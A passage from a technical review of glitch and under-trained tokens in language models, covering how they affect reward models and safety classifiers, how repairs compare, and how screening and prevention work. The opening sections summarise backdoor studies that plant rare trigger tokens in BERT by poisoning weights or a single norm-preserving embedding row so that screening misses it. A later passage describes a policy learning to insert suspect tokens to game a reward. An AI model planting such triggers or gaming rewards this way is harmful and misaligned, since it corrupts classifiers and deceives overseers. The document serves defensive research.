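Older experiments on classifiers show how much a single embedding row can do when someone chooses it deliberately. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, picked five rare strings, including "cf" and "mn", and altered BERT's weights so that the strings would control a classifier even after fine-tuning. The flip rate is the share of texts from the other class that receive the planted verdict when the strings are present:

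| Classifier | Strings added per text | Flip rate, normal BERT | Flip rate, altered BERT | Score on ordinary text, normal → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9 → 92.3 |
| Offensive language | 3 | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 → 79.3 |
| Spam | 30 | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 → 98.8 |

In one hostile film review, a single "cf" raised the predicted probability of a positive verdict from 0.10% to 100%.

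Kurita and colleagues changed the whole model, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, got the same result by changing only the token's row of the embedding matrix. They adjusted the row by gradient descent until sentences containing the token received the chosen label, rescaling the row to its original length after each step. On short film reviews, the flip rate was 100%, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.55%. A text without the token never uses the row, so its score cannot change. On longer reviews, accuracy fell from 93.58% to 93.57%, a difference of two or three reviews out of 25,000, presumably because a few of them contained the token.

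The effect survived three rounds of fine-tuning on clean data, as expected from the fine-tuning gap, with flip rates of 100% on short reviews and 98.8% on long ones. Screening by row length would not find the altered row either.

So one row of normal length can decide almost every verdict while test accuracy shows nothing. Whether an accidentally under-trained row would do the same is another matter, because here an optimiser searched for the harmful vector. Three versions of the film-review experiment show how much that search contributes:

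| Row of the rare token | Negative reviews classified as positive |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.3% |
| Average of ten words typical of positive reviews | 38.6% |
| Optimised for the purpose | 100% |

The first two figures come from Kurita and colleagues and the third from Yang and colleagues, who used different fine-tuning settings. The classifier with the unchanged row misclassified 9.1% of ordinary reviews, so a flip rate of 6.3% is no evidence that the rare strings had any effect. Even a row made from the vectors of positive words changed only about a third of the verdicts.

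A rough calculation also suggests this. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.04, and the highest cosine among 1,000 random directions is only about 0.12. If only one direction were harmful, an accidental row would be unlikely to align closely with it. A real classifier probably has many harmful directions, so the calculation doesn't rule out accidents.

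Kurita and colleagues also measured the flip rate of every word in the vocabulary. In the altered film-review and offensive-language classifiers, the planted strings had far higher flip rates than other words of similar rarity, so rarity alone was not enough to control the output. But the planted strings were not necessarily under-trained, because they were chosen for occurring fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books, and such strings could still have had plenty of training. BERT's reserved entries would have been a better test of accidental failure.

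An unaltered rare string may have had a strong effect in one experiment. Yang and colleagues tested classifiers that compare two sentences, for example to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. These classifiers normally get about 8.5% of pairs wrong, with errors in both directions. With a rare string added, the unaltered classifiers wrongly gave the target verdict to only 0.12% of pairs in one task and 0.06% in the other. The string may have pushed nearly all pairs towards the opposite verdict, but the published figures don't include errors in that direction. An extra nonsense word is also a fair reason to think two questions differ.

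*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that even a planted trigger was less effective when it appeared only once in a long film review or email, and that inserting one every ten words restored the effect to about the level seen in short texts.

More recent work has moved from embedding rows to LoRA adapters, which people share online to customise models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can plant a trigger in an adapter, and that the effect extends beyond the exact trigger. Since an adapter can leave the embedding table unchanged, comparing rows would miss such a trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026) inserts every vocabulary token into a fixed prompt for an image generator and looks for unusually strong responses. The same scan would work on a classifier. Both studies still concern deliberate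 tampering, so they add little about accidental failures.

### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar text

Studies of ordinary errors come closer to accidental failure, although they compare languages and kinds of text rather than single tokens. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports how often two sizes of a safety classifier flag harmless text:

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8 billion parameters | False alarms, 4 billion parameters |
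|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |

Indian and Southeast Asian languages did worst. Yet the smaller model missed a smaller share of harmful text in every other language group than in English, where it missed 9.5%. It therefore seems more inclined to label text "unsafe" when the language is less familiar, which the developers attribute to having less safety data in these languages. This is a gap in fine-tuning, but it affects whole languages, and it isn't clear from the figures whether particular tokens are responsible.

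Results on romanised Hindi suggest that poor token training is only part of the problem. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful texts and harmless lookalikes. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system told the two apart less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Romanised Hindi uses Latin letters, so a tokenizer mostly cuts it into fragments that also occur in English and other European languages. Those fragments should have well-trained embedding rows, so the difficulty more likely lies in what they mean together.

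Sabadin and colleagues also found a system that made the most false alarms and the most misses in the same language. They warn that if a test reports only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A screen for single-token failures should likewise test each token in both harmful and harmless text.

Evidence from other unusual text is mostly anecdotal. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) gives examples of harmless passages that existing classifiers scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for toxicity. These examples include archaic English and foreign-language text with scanning errors, but don't show how common such scores are. *SITO* (2026) measured a commercial safety service's false-alarm rate at 4.3% in Ukrainian and 1.3% in English, a difference that could be due to chance.

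Misspellings are a more common source of unfamiliar token sequences. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) examined a sample of 100 toxic messages that a game-chat classifier had missed and attributed 65 of the misses to misspellings. A misspelling usually splits a familiar word into several fragments, each of which may be common. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a classifier for comments on program code, missed the rare insult "brain is deficient", although each word is common.

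Some single-token errors occur because a token appeared too often with one label during training. *ToxCCIn* (2021) describes false alarms caused by word fragments that are common in toxic comments, and traces one of these fragments to words like "ignorant" and "arrogant". The classifier had learned to treat that fragment as an insult even in harmless words.

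## Repairs and safeguards that have been tested

Researchers have published four methods for repairing glitch tokens in a trained language model. Two change values inside the network as it runs, one edits the token's embedding row, and one replaces the token with other tokens that spell the same string. A repair counts as successful if the model can then repeat the token. Some tests also require the model to spell the token and count its letters.

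### Changing values inside the network

GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues built on their recordings of Llama 2, corrects the outputs of MLP neurons. It first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model to find which neurons almost always exceed a value of 1 and which never do. When a glitch token appears, it adds a number β to the outputs of the usually active neurons and divides the outputs of the usually silent ones by a number α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, for example, a usually active neuron's output rises from 0.4 to 1.9, and a usually silent neuron's output falls from 2 to 0.5.

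These fixed values repaired 36.8% of glitch tokens on average in five chat models. Calculating α and β from the gap between normal and glitch tokens raised the average to 50.1%, with a range from 37.6% in Mistral 7B to 62.6% in Llama 2 7B. But the correction also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%, and its score on HumanEval's programming problems from 12.9% to 10.3%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the repair was less effective when they corrected the layers closest to the output. A reward model's linear head takes its input from those layers.

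Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, let training find the correction. They add a small LoRA adapter to two weight matrices in the MLPs of the later layers and train it on glitch tokens paired with the right answers. Each matrix W becomes

W′ = W + λ × (α/r) × AB

where A and B are the trained matrices, r is their rank (4) and α is a scaling factor (also 4). The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. In Llama 2 7B the adapter has about 1.2 million numbers, compared with 6.7 billion in the model.

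GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.9% of glitch tokens in the same five models. But Fan and colleagues trained and tested the adapter with the same glitch tokens and the same wording of the request, so this figure partly measures how well the adapter memorised its training examples. They also describe the method as lossless, which can only be true for inputs without a listed token. Their list for Gemma 2B had 29,831 tokens. That model's score on GSM8K (primary-school mathematics problems) fell from 11.0% to 9.3% while its MMLU score rose from 38.1% to 40.3%, possibly because listed tokens in the questions switched the adapter on.

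Ordinary fine-tuning is a riskier alternative. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating a token, it scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Fan and colleagues measured a smaller drop for the same model, from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the damage seems to depend on the training method.

### Editing the embedding row

Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit, a repair that requires no training, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It mixes the glitch token's embedding row with the rows of one to ten nearby normal tokens, trying mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It replaces the original row only if the model handles the token correctly with the new one.

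This edit adds no computation when the model runs. In a model with tied input and output embeddings, though, it also changes the token's output row, and therefore how likely the model is to write the token.

### Replacing the token with other tokens

The fourth method, GlitchPatch, leaves the model alone and changes its input. The simplest way to do this would be to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. When Tang and colleagues tried this for all glitch tokens in two models, it broke more tokens than it repaired:

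| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens repaired | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 40.7% (about 12,000) |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 6.5% (about 14,200) |
| Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before → after | 17.2% → 18.9% | 11.9% → 12.7% |

Deleting a glitch token's merge rule can break normal words, because the tokenizer builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from it. Without the merge rule, "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens, and the model no longer passes the tests on it. Also deleting the merge rules for the pieces of each glitch token broke even more normal tokens.

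GlitchPatch avoids this by running the original tokenizer first and then replacing only the glitch tokens in its output. "Infrastructure" stays whole, while a separate "rastructure" might become "ra" and "structure". To find replacements, the method looks for every way of spelling the token's bytes with normal tokens from the whole vocabulary. It ranks these sequences by how often the model fails on their parts and on neighbouring pairs of parts, and tests the best eight. A sequence has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. Twelve further prompts then determine its utility:

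U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

Here "passed" is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token, "fixed" and "broken" count the prompts whose result changed, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passed four prompts, and a three-token replacement fixes six others. If the replacement breaks none, U is 0.495, but if it breaks one, U falls to −0.005, below the required 0.05, and GlitchPatch rejects it. The replacement with the highest U must then pass four new prompts before it enters the table.

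In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5.0%) have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell. GlitchPatch repaired 85.4% of tokens with one to three possible replacement sequences and 98.7% of those with more than 50. It leaves a token unchanged if the model fails all twelve prompts with it, because the formula would then divide by zero. This applied to only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens, but they may be some of the most severely under-trained.

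GlitchPatch's search contributes much of its benefit. In three models, GlitchPatch repaired 85% to 89% of glitch tokens. Splitting each token into the two pieces that formed it repaired 38% to 44%, and splitting tokens into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%, even without a limit on length.

In *LiteToken*, Sun and colleagues use a simpler replacement for the fragments that byte-pair encoding leaves behind. They split each fragment into its pieces, then let the tokenizer merge the pieces again without using any fragment. For instance, " cor" and "ruptions" become " corruption" and "s". Misspellings that produced such fragments lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 score on a question-answering test by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with the modified one. On a test with clean text, the modified tokenizer changed two models' scores by 0.4 points or less. The method covers only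 tokens made of basic Latin characters, so it leaves fragments of other scripts in place.

### Comparison on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared the four repairs on ten models, counting a glitch token as fixed only if the model then passed all three tasks:

| Method | Mean fix rate | Range | Normal tokens broken, all models | Mean preparation time | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
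| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 12.4–36.2% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 50.8–66.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 59.1–81.3% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 80.5–91.0% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

All four methods broke very few of the ten models' combined 1.58 million normal tokens. GlitchPatch broke none because, by design, it changes only inputs that contain a listed token.

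The two older methods did much worse in Tang and colleagues' tests than in their developers' own. For Llama 3.1 8B, Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 95.1% of glitch tokens, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.1%. A likely reason is that Tang and colleagues tested with prompts that differed from the training prompts. The two extra tasks are not the main reason, because all the mean fix rates fall slightly when only failures to repeat a token are counted. Tang and colleagues also developed GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch, and how they set up the competing methods could have made a big difference. They found that GlitchProber made the model about 9% slower, whereas a simple version by Fan and colleagues cut the speed from 66 to 12 tokens per second.

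Repaired tokens still cause errors in realistic tasks. On questions about named entities, exact copying and code completion, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner. It also reduced the share of unsafe outputs in three models from 23.4% to 6.1%. Tang and colleagues give no separate results for under-trained tokens, which are only a small part of their glitch tokens.

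### What could differ in a scoring model

All of these results come from models that generate text. None of the repair experiments measured the scores of a reward model or safety classifier.

The biggest obstacle to repairing a reward model is that nobody knows what score it should give a response that contains " SolidGoldMagikarp". Developers can check whether a model has repeated a string correctly, but they have no correct reward to check a score against. They could replace the name with several ordinary usernames, score each version and use the median as a target. This works for names and other interchangeable words, but not for a token whose exact meaning determines whether the response is good.

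Editing a token's row would change the score of every text that contains the token and of no other text. The edited row could carry over a bias if the neighbours chosen for the edit were common in harmful text or in rejected responses, much like the row that Kurita and colleagues averaged from positive words. GlitchEdit's test would not detect this bias, because a model may repeat a token perfectly and still associate it with the wrong things.

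GlitchCleaner's adapter would affect more than the glitch token, because λ switches it on for the whole text. If only one of two competing responses contained a listed token, slightly different models would score the two. If the adapter added 1 to every reward it affected, and the responses were equally good, the reward model would predict a 73% preference for the one with the glitch token instead of 50%.

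Replacing the token has a different weakness, because the fine-tuning data may not contain the new sequence or even its parts, although the backbone handles the individual tokens well. *GlitchPatch* notes that developers must rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change, including after fine-tuning. A table made for a chat model therefore doesn't carry over to a reward model with the same backbone.

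*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that chat models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the researchers randomly split the same text into different tokens. They got this robustness from instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Both base and chat models recovered the text's meaning but treated it as if it contained misspellings. A reward model might do the same and lower the reward for spelling errors that aren't there.

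The effect is larger outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages and measured these average losses in performance:

| Model | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 21% |

Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. Matching sentences across languages by comparing their embeddings also became less accurate, and that task is closer to scoring than text generation is. But Ghosh and Jyothi changed the tokens of the entire prompt, so replacing one token should have a much smaller effect.

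### Screening texts before scoring

Another option is to keep suspect tokens away from the scoring model. Land and Bartolo mention cleaning a model's input as one use for their detection tools. A full procedure for a reward model or classifier could combine methods that researchers have tested separately:

1. Rank the vocabulary by the weight indicators of the backbone, and count how often each token occurs in the fine-tuning data.
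2. Insert each suspect token into a varied set of ordinary texts, and compare the change in score with the changes that common tokens cause. Testing 1,000 tokens in 50 texts takes 50,000 scorings, about a third of the number in one pass through 77,000 preference pairs.
3. When the system is in use, tokenize each text exactly as the scoring model does and look up every token in the list of suspects. GlitchPatch's lookup and replacement took about 0.2 milliseconds per request.
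4. If a text contains a suspect token, remove the token, retokenize it, decline to score the text or send the text to a person.

The second step matters most because it is the only one that directly measures the failure. But it can miss failures that occur only in certain contexts, such as a token that lowers the reward only inside program code.

Removing the token is the crudest response. It suits a reserved control symbol that a user has pasted into a message, but removing a variable name breaks working code, and removing a word may make a harmful text look harmless. Removal can also join two fragments that the tokenizer then merges into another suspect token, so the system has to check the text again.

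Retokenizing keeps the text intact and is the natural default when a tested replacement exists. Tokens without one, such as single bytes, require one of the other responses.

Declining to score text that contains a suspect token is safe only if this creates no incentive to include one. If a developer gives unscored responses a reward of 0 in reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores ordinary responses around −5, the policy could learn to include a suspect token in every answer. Leaving unscored responses out of the training batch avoids this. There is no neutral option for a safety classifier, because the system must either let the text through or block it.

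A person can judge the text without a tokenizer, but this is slow and expensive. One way to save work is to score both the original and the retokenized text and ask a person only if the scores differ clearly. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, since both could be wrong in the same way, but a large difference shows that at least one is wrong.

Liu, Yu and colleagues show in *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* that a deliberately added token can look statistically normal. A search for outliers may therefore miss it.

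### A worked example

Land and Bartolo's list of 993 suspects for OLMo, with a precision of 17.6% and a recall of 91.6% for confirmed under-trained tokens, gives an idea of how many false alarms such a system might produce. Assume that a developer uses this list without the second step above, that the system scores a million texts, and that 1% of them contain one suspect token each. If all the tokens are equally common, each appears in about ten texts, with these results:

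| | Texts |
|---|---|
| Flagged, with a confirmed token | 1,762 |
| Flagged, without a confirmed token (false alarms) | 8,238 |
| Not flagged, but with a confirmed token (misses) | 161 |

If a person needed three minutes to check each flagged text, checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours, including 412 hours on false alarms. If the developer first compared the scores of the original and retokenized texts, and one in twenty differed clearly, 500 texts would remain to be checked, which would take 25 hours.

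Assuming that all the tokens are equally common overstates the screen's precision. Confirmed tokens should be much rarer in real text, because rarity left them under-trained. If each appeared a tenth as often as the other suspects, only 209 of the 10,000 flagged texts would contain one, and the precision would fall to 2.1%. Misses would also fall, to about 19. And "confirmed" only means that the language model can't repeat the token. If one in ten confirmed tokens also distorted the reward, about 21 of the 10,000 flagged texts would have a wrong score as a result.

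The assumed rate of 1% matters just as much. Tang and colleagues found that 1.9% of the questions from four benchmarks contained a token on their glitch list, but that list is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. The rate also rises with text length. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being on the list, 18% of 200-token responses and 63% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one. A broad list based on failures to repeat, spell or measure a token is therefore a poor way to choose which texts to reject or send to a person.

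False alarms would also fall unevenly across different kinds of text. In Tang and colleagues' benchmarks, 7.6% of the programming problems contained a glitch token, but only 0.6% of the primary-school mathematics problems did. The following split of the million texts assumes a similar gap between code and English prose, and a still higher rate for less common languages:

| Kind of text | Texts | Share flagged | Flagged texts | False alarms |
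|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 900,000 | 0.4% | 3,600 | 2,966 |
| Code | 80,000 | 4% | 3,200 | 2,636 |
| Less common languages | 20,000 | 16% | 3,200 | 2,636 |

The less common languages account for 2% of the texts and 32% of the false alarms. If the system did not score flagged texts, texts in these languages would go unscored 40 times as often as English prose. A safety system that blocks whatever it can't score would block 13% of them by mistake. The rates for prose and less common languages are invented, but a gap is plausible because suspect tokens in multilingual vocabularies are often words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

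Retokenizing would serve these languages better than blocking, but not all of them equally well, since Ghosh and Jyothi found the largest losses where the tokenizer already cuts words into many pieces. Developers should measure false alarms and score changes separately for each language and for code, because an overall rate of 1% would hide the 16%.

### Prevention

Under-trained tokens are easier to avoid when building the tokenizer than to repair afterwards. Land and Bartolo recommend training the tokenizer on data that represents the model's own training text, and processing text the same way for the tokenizer, the model's training and its later use. Even small differences can show up in the vocabulary. Yi 9B's includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because software mishandled the line-break code "\n" and left the n attached to the next word. In Mistral's models, most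 under-trained tokens are strings of punctuation that end in a carriage return, an invisible character that some systems put at the end of a line.

They also advise developers to look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while the tokenizer is still easy to change. They suggest limiting how much each document can add to a pair's count, to stop a single repetitive file from creating tokens.

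Two modified versions of byte-pair encoding keep leftover fragments out of the model's vocabulary. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) removes a fragment during tokenizer training as soon as it becomes useless, such as "entucky" once "Kentucky" exists, and gives its place to another token. *Pruned BPE* (2026) keeps all the merge rules but leaves rare fragments out of the vocabulary. For example, "rastructure" could remain a merge step towards "Infrastructure" without having its own embedding row.

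Developers who adapt an existing tokenizer to a new language can easily create unreachable tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports that taking new entries from a separately trained tokenizer added tokens that the merge rules never produce, whereas continuing the original training on new text added none. Removing the rarest tokens also made many others unreachable, because the merge rules build some longer tokens from rare ones. Removing only tokens that no other token depends on worked better. The round-trip test finds unreachable tokens from both kinds of change, and it needs only the tokenizer, so developers can run it after every change.

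Developers can still reset an existing backbone's unused rows to the average of the trained ones before fine-tuning it into a scoring model. Nobody has measured how this affects rewards or safety scores. Resetting is reasonable for reserved tokens, which have no meaning to lose. But a rare Korean character's row may contain a little useful information, and resetting several such rows would make the characters indistinguishable. Developers should also save the list of suspected tokens first, because a reset row no longer has the unusual length or direction that identified it.

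Ghosh and Jyothi used LoRA to fine-tune models on texts tokenized in several different ways, and the models became less sensitive to unusual tokenization. Even training on English alone helped in other languages. Training a reward model this way would make the replacement sequences it later receives less unfamiliar, and the same preference data would cover more of the vocabulary.
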